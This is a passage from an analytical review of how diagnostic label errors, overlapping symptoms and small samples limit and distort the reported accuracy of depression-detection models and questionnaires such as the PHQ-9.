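κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports on 60 people who took the same interview twice. Both interviews found a history of major depression in 17 people and no such history in 37. The results differed for the other six, so agreement was 54/60, or 0.90. Each interview found a history of major depression in 20 people, so agreement by chance would be (20/60)² + (40/60)², or about 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56),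 or about 0.77.

Ordinary diagnosis is much less consistent than diagnosis by structured interview. In the trials reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The table compares the results with those of a 2026 meta-analysis of structured interviews by Xie and colleagues.

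| Condition | Kappa, usual clinical interviews (95% interval) | Kappa, structured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.28 (0.20–0.35) | about 0.63 (all depressive disorders) |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02–0.36) | about 0.63 (all anxiety disorders) |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34–0.59) | 0.55 (all non-affective psychoses) |

The figure for major depression combines four centres, whose kappas ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. At the Houston centre, kappa was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, so when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did so only about 52% of the time. The criteria had not changed since the previous edition of the manual, so new wording does not explain the low agreement. An editorial in the same journal, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, called the result "obviously a problem".

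Xie and colleagues reviewed 57 studies in which people had a structured interview twice. HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports that they pooled 46 of the studies, with 8,146 participants, and found an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders. The separate figures for depression and anxiety come from *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health* by NovoPsych, a company that promotes its own questionnaires and note-taking software. According to NovoPsych, results varied widely between studies, and neither the choice of interview nor the time between interviews explained why.

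Structured interviews seem to help most with depression and anxiety, perhaps because clinicians who choose their own questions ask about different symptoms. The comparison is rough, though, because the field trials deliberately included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, who are harder to diagnose.

Older trials reported higher agreement, including a kappa of 0.81 for schizophrenia in 1980, but they were easier tests. For a third of the patients in the 1980 trials, both clinicians rated the same interview, and many of the DSM-IV trials in the 1990s used videotapes. Agreement is also easier when two people read the same transcript. It shows that they interpret the words alike, but not how much the patient's answers would change on another day or with another interviewer.

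Doctors often disagree on a diagnosis even when they read the same written case. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries up to two written cases each, from a set of nine. Two doctors with the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. This is an agreement score of 0.48 on a scale similar to kappa. Psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees.

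For the one case of depression, 88% of doctors chose a depressive disorder. Only 37% to 54% recognised each of the three cases of schizophrenia, and for one of them more doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder than schizophrenia. In the field trials, however, clinicians agreed more about schizophrenia than about depression. A single textbook-like case is weak evidence about depression in general, but the difference suggests that much of the difficulty in diagnosing depression is getting the same information from a patient twice.

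### The PHQ cutoff against an interview

Everyone who takes the PHQ-9 answers the same questions and is scored the same way, but the score may not match a diagnosis. The main evidence on how well the two match is a meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the meta-analysis database covers 100 studies and 44,503 people, 10% of them with major depression. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 against semi-structured interviews at the usual cutoff of 10.

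At the database's 10% prevalence, those figures imply that only 39% of people who score 10 or more have major depression. Most of the rest presumably have milder symptoms or another reason for sleeping badly and feeling tired.

The result also depends on the type of interview. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer can ask extra questions and use clinical judgement, while in a fully structured one, the interviewer reads out a script. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* reports that the PHQ-9's sensitivity drops to between 0.67 and 0.75 when compared against fully structured interviews. The drop may reflect errors in the interviews rather than in the PHQ-9. A conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* describes scripted interviews as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid,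 since two interviewers who read out the same script can easily make the same mistake.

Results for particular groups can be far from the average. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* tested 676 South African patients in care for chronic illnesses. A structured interview found major depression in 77 of them, but only 32 of those 77 scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. Lowering the cutoff to 5 would have caught 62, but it would also have wrongly flagged 28% of the patients without major depression. Across the 100 studies in Negeri and colleagues' database, the best cutoff ranged from 3 to 18. Half of the studies had 28 or fewer depressed people, so chance accounts for some of that spread.

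Scoring the PHQ-9 by the pattern of symptoms instead of the total doesn't remove the mismatch. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compared this scoring with a structured interview in a German survey of 4,483 adults and reported a kappa of 0.43 for their agreement. Just over half of the people this scoring identified as cases were also cases in the interview.

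### The score of a perfect detector

Errors in the labels put a ceiling on the score that even a flawless model can get. E-DAIC has 275 participants, of whom 86 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Suppose that this cutoff has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, as the PHQ-9 does in the meta-analysis. Then about 64 participants really had major depression, because 0.85 × 64 + 0.15 × 211 is about 86. A perfect detector would flag exactly those 64 people, and researchers would score it like this:

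| | Labelled depressed | Labelled not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (has major depression) | 54 | 10 |
| Not flagged (does not) | 32 | 179 |

Its sensitivity would be 54/86, or 0.63, and its macro-F1 would be 0.81. All 42 apparent errors, 32 misses and 10 false alarms, would be errors in the questionnaire labels. The combined model in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* also found 54 of the 86 and missed 32, though not necessarily the same people. Its macro-F1 was below this ceiling, at 0.723, only because it raised 34 false alarms instead of 10.

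The same assumptions give a ceiling of about 0.82 on the DAIC-WOZ development set, where several systems have reported 0.90. Better detection of major depression cannot explain the higher scores. With only 35 people in the set, they could be due to luck or overfitting. The models may also have learned to predict how people fill in the questionnaire, including the questionnaire's errors. For instance, someone exhausted by chronic pain might score 10 and also talk about being exhausted.

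The ceiling is an estimate, and it would be higher if the PHQ-8 were more accurate among these participants. It applies to models that predict a yes-or-no diagnosis. A model that ranks people by severity can exceed it because the questionnaire measures severity. The probability from gpt-oss-120b reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with about 0.79 for a perfect yes-or-no detector here.

A perfect detector would score much lower in the South African clinics. It would flag all 77 depressed patients, but 45 of them would count as false alarms because the questionnaire had not labelled them as depressed. The 21 people whom the questionnaire had wrongly labelled as depressed would count as misses, so the detector's F1 for depression would be 0.49.

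Errors in clinicians' diagnoses also limit how well a detector can score. If two clinicians make their errors independently and the patient's condition stays the same, a perfect detector's correlation with either clinician's diagnosis is the square root of the clinicians' kappa. That is about 0.79 for a structured interview for depression and 0.53 for the usual clinical interviews in the DSM-5 trials. An excellent model could therefore look mediocre in a study that takes its labels from ordinary health records.

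### Labels taken from the same words

When the label comes from the conversation that the model reads, errors in the label instead make the model look more accurate than it is. For example, a helpline might get 100 callers, 30 of them in real danger. Twenty of those 30 talk about suicide, as do 10 callers who are not in danger, and a counsellor labels everyone who talks about it "high risk". A model that recognises suicidal talk perfectly will agree with the counsellor on every call and score 100%, but it will miss a third of the callers in danger, and a third of its flags will be false alarms.

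The model and the counsellor made the same mistakes because they had the same evidence. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo agreed much more closely with the interviewer's symptom count than with a separate questionnaire.

Experts asked to settle disagreements between a model and a questionnaire can miss the same symptoms as the model. For *DepressLLM* (2025), two psychiatrists reviewed cases in which the model's estimate and the PHQ-9 disagreed, and they often sided with the model. Two participants had scored 5 and 6, which the study counted as depressed, but the model predicted 0 and both psychiatrists judged them normal. One comment called the model's judgement appropriate "based on interview content alone" but noted that so little talk of distress made an accurate assessment difficult. The questionnaire may have been wrong about these two people, or they may have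 had symptoms they did not mention, in which case the psychiatrists and the model missed them for the same reason.

Agreement among models is weak evidence for the same reason. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* compared models after making each one flag the same number of people. Pairs of reasonably accurate models disagreed with each other on 18% of participants, but the models disagreed with the questionnaire on 24%. For some participants, the models agreed with each other but not with the participant's self-report, and a majority vote would not correct those cases.

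Circular labels are acceptable when the target is the words themselves. Disorganised speech is a property of speech, so a rater who has only the transcript is judging the right thing. The same is true when a system checks whether a message mentions a suicide plan. Circular labels become a problem when a paper presents agreement with them as evidence that a system accurately assesses the person.

### Diagnoses or questionnaires as labels

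Models trained on clinicians' diagnoses appear to perform better than models trained on questionnaires. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, pooled 15 models from 11 studies, leaving out those developed only on public datasets such as DAIC-WOZ. They converted each model's sensitivity and specificity into a correlation, which averaged 0.688 for the eight models trained on clinicians' diagnoses and 0.500 for the seven trained on labels from the PHQ-9 questionnaire (*p* = 0.03). They conclude that the source of the labels is a key factor in performance.

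Label errors are large enough to produce the whole gap. Take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against the true diagnosis, which is a correlation of about 0.69 on the review's scale. Now score it against a questionnaire that is equally accurate and makes independent errors, in a group where half the people are depressed. The model and the questionnaire agree when both are right or both are wrong:

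0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

The model's apparent sensitivity and specificity fall to 0.745, and the correlation falls to about 0.51. That is almost exactly the difference Zhang and colleagues found.

But the two groups of models also differ in their data and methods. All seven models with PHQ-9 labels used written text, such as messages and social media posts, while seven of the eight with clinicians' diagnoses used transcribed speech. Five of the eight models with clinicians' diagnoses used deep learning, compared with one of the seven with PHQ-9 labels, and deep learning had an even larger advantage in the review (0.731 against 0.486). The single deep learning model with PHQ-9 labels had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.76, which converts to a correlation of about 0.72. That is slightly better than the average model with clinicians' diagnoses, though its sample had only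 about 16 depressed people.

The samples labelled by clinicians also tended to be easier to classify. In six of the eight, between 50% and 55% of people were depressed, which suggests that researchers recruited patients and healthy people in about equal numbers. This design leaves out many people who are hard to classify, such as those with mild symptoms or a recent recovery. Only one of the seven PHQ-9 samples was close to an even split, with 46% depressed. If some clinicians made their diagnosis in the interview that the model later read, this circularity would have further raised the scores on the clinician-labelled samples.

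Better labels probably improve a model's results, but comparing patients with healthy volunteers seems to improve them more. Emden and colleagues used the same questionnaire throughout, and their diary model still did much worse among people with a history of depression than across all participants. Researchers could settle this by giving one group of people both a structured interview and a PHQ-9, then training the same model on each set of labels.

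### What a model adds to a questionnaire

*Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) analysed 550 recordings of telephone interviews with 267 people in Germany who were in hospital for depression or had recently left. The study had no healthy volunteers. It had good labels, which came from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, and 28% of the recordings were from people who were depressed at the time. The model used only the sound of the voice.

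| Method | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice analysis | 66% | 70% | 62% |
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 10 | 73% | 66% | 80% |
| Hamilton scale, cutoff of 8 | 73% | 83% | 62% |
| Quick Inventory (clinician's version), cutoff of 6 | 74% | 87% | 61% |

Voice analysis correctly flagged 109 recordings from depressed people, seven more than the PHQ-9 questionnaire did, but it raised 152 false alarms, compared with 81 for the questionnaire. A clinic that already has the questionnaire would gain almost no accuracy by adding voice analysis. A model trained on the PHQ-9 answers had a balanced accuracy of 73% with or without voice, and adding voice raised accuracy by one percentage point for each of the other two scales.

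Transcripts might add more to a questionnaire than sound does, since they predicted depression scores much better in Emden and colleagues' diaries. Few studies can test this, because most use the questionnaire as the label. Chen and colleagues propose their detector for doctor's visits as a complement to existing screening, but they scored it against the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 itself would have scored 100% on that test, so the result can only show how well the detector substitutes for the questionnaire.

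The PHQ-9 has one scoring rule, but when a prompted language model is used in place of the form, its answer depends on choices that have nothing to do with the patient. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* compared 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in summed symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. On average, two combinations that each had an AUROC of at least 0.70 gave opposite answers for 40% of participants. In some versions the model answered with letters, and reversing their order, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

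Questionnaires can correct some of this. When the study used 40 participants' PHQ-8 scores to reset each combination's cutoff, accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. A clinic would therefore need to give some patients the questionnaire before it could trust the software with the others. If it only wanted to estimate how many of its patients were depressed, the 40 questionnaires alone would be nearly as good, because adding the models' ratings made the estimate only slightly more precise.

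The strongest argument for using a model is that it could detect depression in patients who never fill in the PHQ-9 or who play down their symptoms on it. To test that, researchers would need to conduct structured interviews with people who left the PHQ-9 blank or scored below 10, then count how many of the depressed people among them the model had identified.

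## Overlapping symptoms and the problem of telling disorders apart

A model can match accurate depression labels without detecting depression in particular. People with anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or schizophrenia may also sleep badly, lose interest in things and talk about being unhappy. The model may therefore be detecting the general distress that these conditions have in common. Most studies cannot rule this out, because they compare people who have one disorder with people who are well.

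### Shared symptoms

The DSM-5 criteria for four conditions overlap as follows.

| Symptom | Major depression | Generalised anxiety | PTSD | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed sleep | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Poor concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fatigue | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Restlessness | Yes, if others can see it | Yes | – | – |
| Irritability | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Loss of interest or motivation | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
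| Guilt or self-blame | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | – | – | – |
| Excessive worry | – | Yes | – | – |
| Intrusive memories or flashbacks | – | – | Yes | – |
| Delusions or hallucinations | – | – | – | Yes |

The negative symptoms of schizophrenia can resemble severe depression, even though schizophrenia looks the most distinct of these disorders. A person with either condition may avoid company and give short, flat answers. A transcript leaves out facial expressions and tone of voice, which might help a clinician tell the two apart.

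Forbes, Neo and colleagues (2023), in *Elemental psychopathology*, counted how often symptoms recur across 202 diagnoses in the DSM-5. They split combined criteria, so that "insomnia or hypersomnia" became two symptoms, and treated two symptoms as the same if one questionnaire item could cover both. That left 628 distinct symptoms, of which 397 belong to a single diagnosis and 231 to more than one. Insomnia appears in 22 diagnoses, difficulty concentrating in 17 and irritability in 16.

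Depression has unusually few symptoms of its own. Forbes and colleagues divided it into 20 symptoms, all of which recur in other chapters of the manual, and 10 of the manual's 15 most repeated symptoms are symptoms of depression. They suggest that each chapter's committee kept its own diagnoses distinct, but that nobody did this for diagnoses in different chapters, such as depression and anxiety.

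The count somewhat exaggerates the overlap because the researchers ignored how long symptoms last, how severe they are and what causes them. Clinicians use these details to separate disorders. A diagnosis of generalised anxiety, for instance, requires six months of worry. But many transcripts leave these details out too.

Questionnaire scores overlap heavily too. The correlation between the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety was 0.80 in *Improving recognition of common mental health disorders in Cambodia* and 0.87 in a Swedish study, *Psychological distress, financial literacy, loneliness, and coping in relation to financial difficulties*. The correlation may be partly due to the format, since both forms cover the same two weeks and offer the same four answers. In a German survey, *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the GAD-7*, the GAD-7's items were more closely related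 to the PHQ-9 than to another anxiety scale. A model that learns to predict PHQ-9 scores will therefore predict GAD-7 scores fairly well, even if it has learned nothing about anxiety.

### Why healthy controls cannot settle the question

Suppose a program detects only general distress. It flags 80 of 100 depressed people, 80 of 100 people with an anxiety disorder, and 20 of 100 healthy people. If researchers tested it on the depressed and healthy groups, it would be right about 160 of 200 people, or 80%, and they might call it a depression detector. If they tested it on the depressed and anxious groups, it would be right about the 80 depressed people it flagged and the 20 anxious people it did not, or 50%, which is the same as guessing.

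The same program has a specificity of 0.80 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so a published specificity means little unless the paper also describes the people without the disorder. In the Suicide Thought Markers study, for example, the AUROC fell when the comparison group included people with a mental illness.

Comparing two disorders can also mislead if one group is more severely ill. If the anxious people in the example were less distressed and the program flagged only 60 of them, its accuracy would rise to 60%, even though it was measuring only severity and nothing specific to depression.

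### Evidence that models detect distress

The clearest indication of a general distress signal comes from *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026), by the former machine learning team at Kintsugi, the company that sought FDA authorisation for its voice software. The team built a network with one output for depression and another for anxiety. They trained it on recordings of more than 23,000 Americans talking about subjects such as a favourite holiday or sport, and tested it on about 5,000 others. The network uses only sound, but the team trained part of it to imitate a model that processed the transcripts.

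In the test group, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores correlated at 0.846. The network's depression and anxiety outputs correlated at 0.999, so it ranked almost everyone the same on both. Abramenko and colleagues call the reason an open question, although they also describe the signals the network extracts as specific to depression and anxiety.

A simple explanation is that the recordings revealed only general distress, *G*. The best available predictions would then be

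predicted PHQ-9 = *a* + *b* × *G*

predicted GAD-7 = *c* + *d* × *G*

Both predictions increase linearly with the same number, so they correlate perfectly even though the questionnaire scores do not. The network's design may have contributed, because the two outputs share most of their layers. The team's text-only model had similar AUROCs for depression (0.747) and anxiety (0.736), but the team does not report how closely that model's two outputs agreed.

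Prompted models that read interviews show a similar pattern. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* found that only 4% of its 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule tracked depression scores in DAIC-WOZ significantly better than they tracked PTSD severity. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.84, so even a model that detected only depression would have tracked both. Better evidence is that, among participants who scored below the cutoff for depression, the models flagged those with more PTSD symptoms more often than their depression scores would predict.

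Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*, used the same corpus to detect PTSD. A questionnaire identified 56 of the 189 participants as having it. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the participants' words and the DSM-5 criteria for PTSD. Its F1 was 0.86 among participants with depression and 0.42 among the rest. The five other methods they tested also did better in the depressed group.

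The high F1 score is weak evidence that the model recognised PTSD, because F1 rises when a condition is common. Only one set of counts fits the published figures: of the 42 people whom Chen and colleagues counted as depressed, the model correctly identified 31 as having PTSD and one as not having it. So at least 31 of the 42 had PTSD, and labelling all 42 as having it would have given an F1 of at least 0.85.

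Severity explains some of the gap between the groups. People with both conditions had a median score of 59.5 on the PTSD questionnaire, compared with 49.5 for those with PTSD alone. Among people without PTSD, the model made more mistakes as symptoms increased, correctly classifying 89% of those with the fewest symptoms but only 56% of those with the most. The comparison is also flawed because the group "without depression" probably includes the 14 depressed people in DAIC-WOZ's official test set.

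### Direct comparisons of depression and anxiety

Depression and anxiety seem to be associated with partly different language patterns. For *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 486 adults in Philadelphia. Trained interviewers first asked what problems people had been having, then went through the symptoms of each disorder. The researchers analysed only the answers to the opening questions, which averaged 897 words. Their labels were the interviewers' separate severity ratings for depression and generalised anxiety. These ratings had a correlation of 0.55, well below the usual correlation between the depression and anxiety questionnaires.

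Many of the language features associated with depression were also associated with anxiety. To find the differences, Stade and colleagues tested each feature against one disorder while holding the severity of the other constant. "I" words, sadness words and a lack of positive emotion were relatively specific to depression, while negations and a broad range of negative emotion were relatively specific to anxiety. A language-based measure of depression was, surprisingly, also relatively specific to anxiety, which suggests that a program named for one disorder can be more closely tied to another.

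The make-up of the sample shows how well a pure distress detector could do even when some patients have only anxiety.

| Diagnosis | People |
|---|---|
| Depression and generalised anxiety | 167 |
| Generalised anxiety only | 106 |
| Depression only | 61 |
| Neither | 152 |

If a program recognised perfectly whether someone had depression or generalised anxiety but could not tell which, it might diagnose both in everyone with either disorder. It would then find all 228 people with depression and correctly clear 152 of the 258 without it, for a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Its balanced accuracy for generalised anxiety would be 0.86. Both scores would look respectable in a paper, although the program could not separate the two disorders. The failure would show only among the 167 people with a single diagnosis, all of whom it would misdiagnose.

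Stade and colleagues also trained models on the transcripts and found that language helped predict the severity of each disorder beyond what other clinical and demographic facts did. This suggests that transcripts contain some information about particular disorders. But the differences in word use may not hold across kinds of text. In *From the p-Factor to Cognitive Content*, Eyrikaya and Dağ (2025) had Turkish adults complete unfinished sentences in writing and used a questionnaire to sort them into groups with depression, anxiety, both or neither. In their data, frequent use of "I" was a sign of anxiety rather than depression. The anxious group also wrote more hopefully than the depressed group, whose answers were negative and hopeless.

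The studies differ in language, task and labels, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree about the word "I". Eyrikaya and Dağ's participants were mostly students or graduates, and only 119 had anxiety without depression, compared with about 500 who had both. Models also did poorly on the same four-way choice in Sun and colleagues' therapy sessions.

### Schizophrenia and conditions that resemble it

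Wernicke's aphasia is a language disorder, usually caused by a stroke, in which people speak fluently but make little sense. Doctors sometimes mistake it for psychosis, which delays treatment for the stroke. In *From thought to language*, van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026) tested whether software could distinguish transcripts of 34 people with aphasia from those of 27 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. They measured grammar, repetition and the similarity of neighbouring words and sentences, and classified each person using a model trained on all the others.

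The model separated aphasia from schizophrenia-spectrum disorders with 93.0% accuracy. However, the transcripts for each disorder came from a different collection with its own healthy controls, and the same method separated the two control groups with 96.4% accuracy. The collections differed in their questions, transcription rules and speakers' ages, with people with aphasia averaging 66 and those with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders averaging 24. The model's accuracy could therefore be due to differences between the collections rather than between the disorders.

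To get around this, the researchers gave one answer at a time to Mistral Small 3, an open language model that had not been trained on either collection. It was right about 79% of the time with a minimal prompt and 76% with a prompt that described how each group typically speaks. This is better evidence of a real difference, though the model could still have used clues such as a mention of grandchildren or the stroke.

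Telling patients with schizophrenia from healthy people was much harder, with an accuracy of about 62%. Most of these patients had only mild language problems. When the model had to choose among aphasia, schizophrenia and health, it was right 68% of the time, and presumably most of its errors were confusing schizophrenia with health or the reverse.

Bipolar disorder would be a harder comparison because, like schizophrenia, it can involve delusions and disorganised speech. *Machine Learning and Non-Affective Psychosis* (Ferrara, Franchini and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on identifying psychosis, but none of the speech studies it describes separates schizophrenia from bipolar disorder. It does describe one study that tested this with blood markers, and another that used EEG recordings of brain activity to separate schizophrenia from depression. The table compares their accuracy with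 that of the speech study.

| Data | Disorders | First disorder against healthy people | Second disorder against healthy people | One disorder against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood markers | Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | 77.5% | 72.5% | 49% |
| EEG | Schizophrenia and depression | 71.3% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| Transcripts | Schizophrenia and Wernicke's aphasia | 62.3% | 97.4% | 93.0% |

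Like the distress detector in the worked example, the blood markers distinguished people with each disorder from healthy people fairly well but could not tell the two disorders apart. Transcripts would not necessarily fail in the same way, because they record what people report as well as how they say it. A patient's description of a week of spending sprees without sleep is evidence of possible mania that a blood marker would not provide.

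### Several labels per person

One response is to label each person separately for each disorder, since many patients have more than one. In Stade and colleagues' sample, half of the people with either disorder had both. A model that can assign only one diagnosis would miss at least one diagnosis for each of those people.

To tell disorders apart, researchers have to assess every participant for every condition, and informative cases are scarce. Stade and colleagues recruited 486 people but found only 61 with depression and no generalised anxiety. Four disorders have 16 possible combinations, some of which would have almost no participants in any affordable study. Researchers could recruit more people with a single disorder, but a model tested only on them might do badly with ordinary patients.

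Training a model on separate labels for each disorder doesn't guarantee that its scores will distinguish between them. Abramenko and colleagues' network was trained with both labels for every person, yet its two scores were nearly identical. A paper that reports results for several disorders should therefore give the correlation between the model's outputs alongside the correlation between the labels.

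### Single symptoms

Software could instead report symptoms such as poor sleep, guilt or hearing voices, and leave the diagnosis to a clinician. Transcripts suit this approach because a patient's report of insomnia is evidence of insomnia whichever disorder causes it. A clinician could check the passage where the patient mentioned it and ask how long it had lasted. Forbes and colleagues' count is also somewhat encouraging, because most distinct symptoms belong to only one diagnosis, although the common ones belong to more than one.

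But a list of symptom ratings can be less detailed than it looks, because a model can base all of them on one overall impression of how unwell someone is. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* had models rate eight symptoms of depression separately. The ratings were highly consistent with one another (median Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), but across the 880 combinations, consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02).

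Researchers could check for this by testing whether a model's sleep rating matches the patient's own answer about sleep better than it matches the answer about appetite. These answers would be less reliable labels than total scores, because each comes from a single question with four possible answers. And unless the interviewer asked about appetite, the transcript may contain nothing about it to rate.

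### Dimensions instead of diagnoses

A more radical response is to stop using diagnoses as the target. Dimensional models instead describe people by how strongly they show several traits, such as general distress, low positive emotion or bodily tension. In *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, Forbes, Baillie and colleagues regrouped the DSM-5's symptoms according to which ones occur together. The symptoms of some disorders stayed together, while other disorders proved to be mixtures of symptoms from different groups. A commentary on the work, *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms*, reports that major depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD did not appear as distinct clusters.

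This does not mean that everything reduces to distress. Esteller‐Collado, Prieto-Vila and colleagues (2026) analysed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers from 1,704 Spanish primary care patients with a bifactor model, which treats each answer as a mixture:

answer = *a* × general distress + *b* × specific factor + error

Each item also reflects a specific factor, which is depression for some items and anxiety for others. General distress accounted for 40% of the variation that the items had in common, which the researchers call "relevant but not dominant". However, the specific factors reliably explained only 22% of the variation in depression scores and 27% in anxiety scores. Depression and anxiety therefore have distinct features to detect, but a questionnaire's total score is a poor label for training a model to detect them.

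The Mood and Anxiety Symptom Questionnaire is better suited to telling depression and anxiety apart, because it has separate scales for general distress, the lack of pleasure typical of depression and the physical arousal typical of anxiety. Stade and colleagues gave it to some of their participants, and several of their findings on word use held up with this measure. A model trained on such scales could identify, for example, someone with high distress but ordinary levels of pleasure.

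Few transcripts are labeled with symptom dimensions. Dimensional scores would reflect symptoms more faithfully than diagnoses do, but a clinic would still have to decide whom to treat and how. Treatment guidelines, insurance codes and drug trials mostly refer to diagnoses, so someone would have to choose cutoffs for the scores.

### Whether a distress signal is enough

A general signal may be enough for a first screen, because the screen only determines who gets a proper assessment, where a clinician can work out what is wrong. Broglia and Vos (2026) make a similar argument about questionnaires in *Statistical relations among the CORE-10, PHQ-9 and GAD-7*. In their study, 1,103 people seeking therapy at an English community clinic filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the CORE-10, a ten-item measure of general distress. The three scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.78, and Broglia and Vos conclude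 that one measure may be enough at the start of treatment.

Models can also predict disorders as a combined category. NIH's *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026) describes models that used interviews with children about early stress to predict "depressive or anxiety disorders" up to six years later. Combining the two loses little if a child at high risk would get the same extra support for either.

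The argument is convincing for a family doctor's patients, most of whom are not in great distress, but much weaker for clients of a mental health clinic. At the clinic Broglia and Vos studied, 87% of clients scored above the CORE-10's cutoff, so a distress detector would flag most clients and give the staff little useful information.

A general screen is also risky where the next step depends on the diagnosis. Antidepressants can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder, and a person whose speech has recently become nonsensical may need a brain scan. A doctor who receives an alert labelled "depression" may check only for depression. An alert labelled "distress" would be more accurate and would leave the doctor to investigate the cause.

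A company that wants to sell a product as a depression detector should have to provide more evidence than this. The most useful figure would be how often the detector flags people who have an anxiety disorder but no depression, compared with people who have neither. Stade and colleagues' collection has 106 people in the first group and 152 in the second, which is enough for a first estimate.

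## Small samples and reported accuracy

Researchers usually test software for detecting mental disorders on a few dozen to a few hundred people. With so few people, chance alone can move a score far above or below the model's true accuracy. Papers tend to report the best of many attempts, so published scores are probably too high on average.

### Why clinical samples are small

A structured diagnostic interview takes a trained person's time for every participant, including the healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues describe clinical diagnosis as costly. The depression models in their meta-analysis had samples of 77 to 749 people, with a median of 110. *A Convenient and Low-Cost Model of Depression Screening and Early Warning* attributes the small size of depression datasets to patients' privacy and the difficulty of getting patients to comply. Institutions that hold suitable transcripts often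 cannot share them. The Beijing hotline's full transcripts, for example, had to stay inside the hospital.

Rare outcomes make recruitment harder still. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within five percentage points either way, researchers need about

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

true cases. In a clinic where one patient in ten is depressed, they would have to interview about 2,460 patients to find that many. If 20% of people at clinical high risk become psychotic, they would need about 1,230 participants and years of follow-up. The Columbia team interviewed people over about five years and ended up with five converters.

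### What a small test can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Columbia study identified all five future patients. If its true sensitivity were *s*, the chance of finding all five would be *s*⁵. The lower limit of the interval is the value at which such a good result would occur only 2.5% of the time:

*s*⁵ = 0.025, so *s* = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

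The result is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity from about 48% to 100%. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for other results. The row for a 56-person test set is an invented example that uses the size of E-DAIC's official test set.

| Result | Count | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, future patients identified | 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| Emory held-out group, future patients identified | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28–99% |
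| Dep-LLM on DAIC-WOZ, depressed people found | 10 of 14 | 71% | 42–92% |
| Japanese conversations, patients with schizophrenia identified | 16 of 21 | 76% | 53–92% |
| 56-person test set, people classified correctly | 45 of 56 | 80% | 68–90% |
| Primary care visits, depressed patients flagged | 187 of 253 | 74% | 68–79% |

A system with a true accuracy of 72% and one with a true accuracy of 88% could both score 80% on 56 people. Sensitivity is even less certain, because it depends only on the depressed people in the set. If 17 of the 56 were depressed, about the same share as in the whole corpus, a model that found 13 of them would have a sensitivity of 76%, with a confidence interval from 50% to 93%.

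*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) found similar results with brain scans. It tested the same trained classifier on different groups of 50 people, and the classifier's accuracy averaged 66% but ranged from 48% to 88%. In groups of 10, a dummy program that had learned nothing scored from 10% to 100%.

Figures that researchers calculate from a small test's results can be even more uncertain. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged one of the 26 Beijing callers who did not later commit a suicidal act, so its specificity could be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%. Even if its sensitivity is exactly what the test found, the share of flagged callers who go on to act could be anywhere from 17% to 98% at the hotline's real rate of suicidal acts.

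These intervals account only for chance variation in who was tested, not for leakage, labelling errors or differences between clinics.

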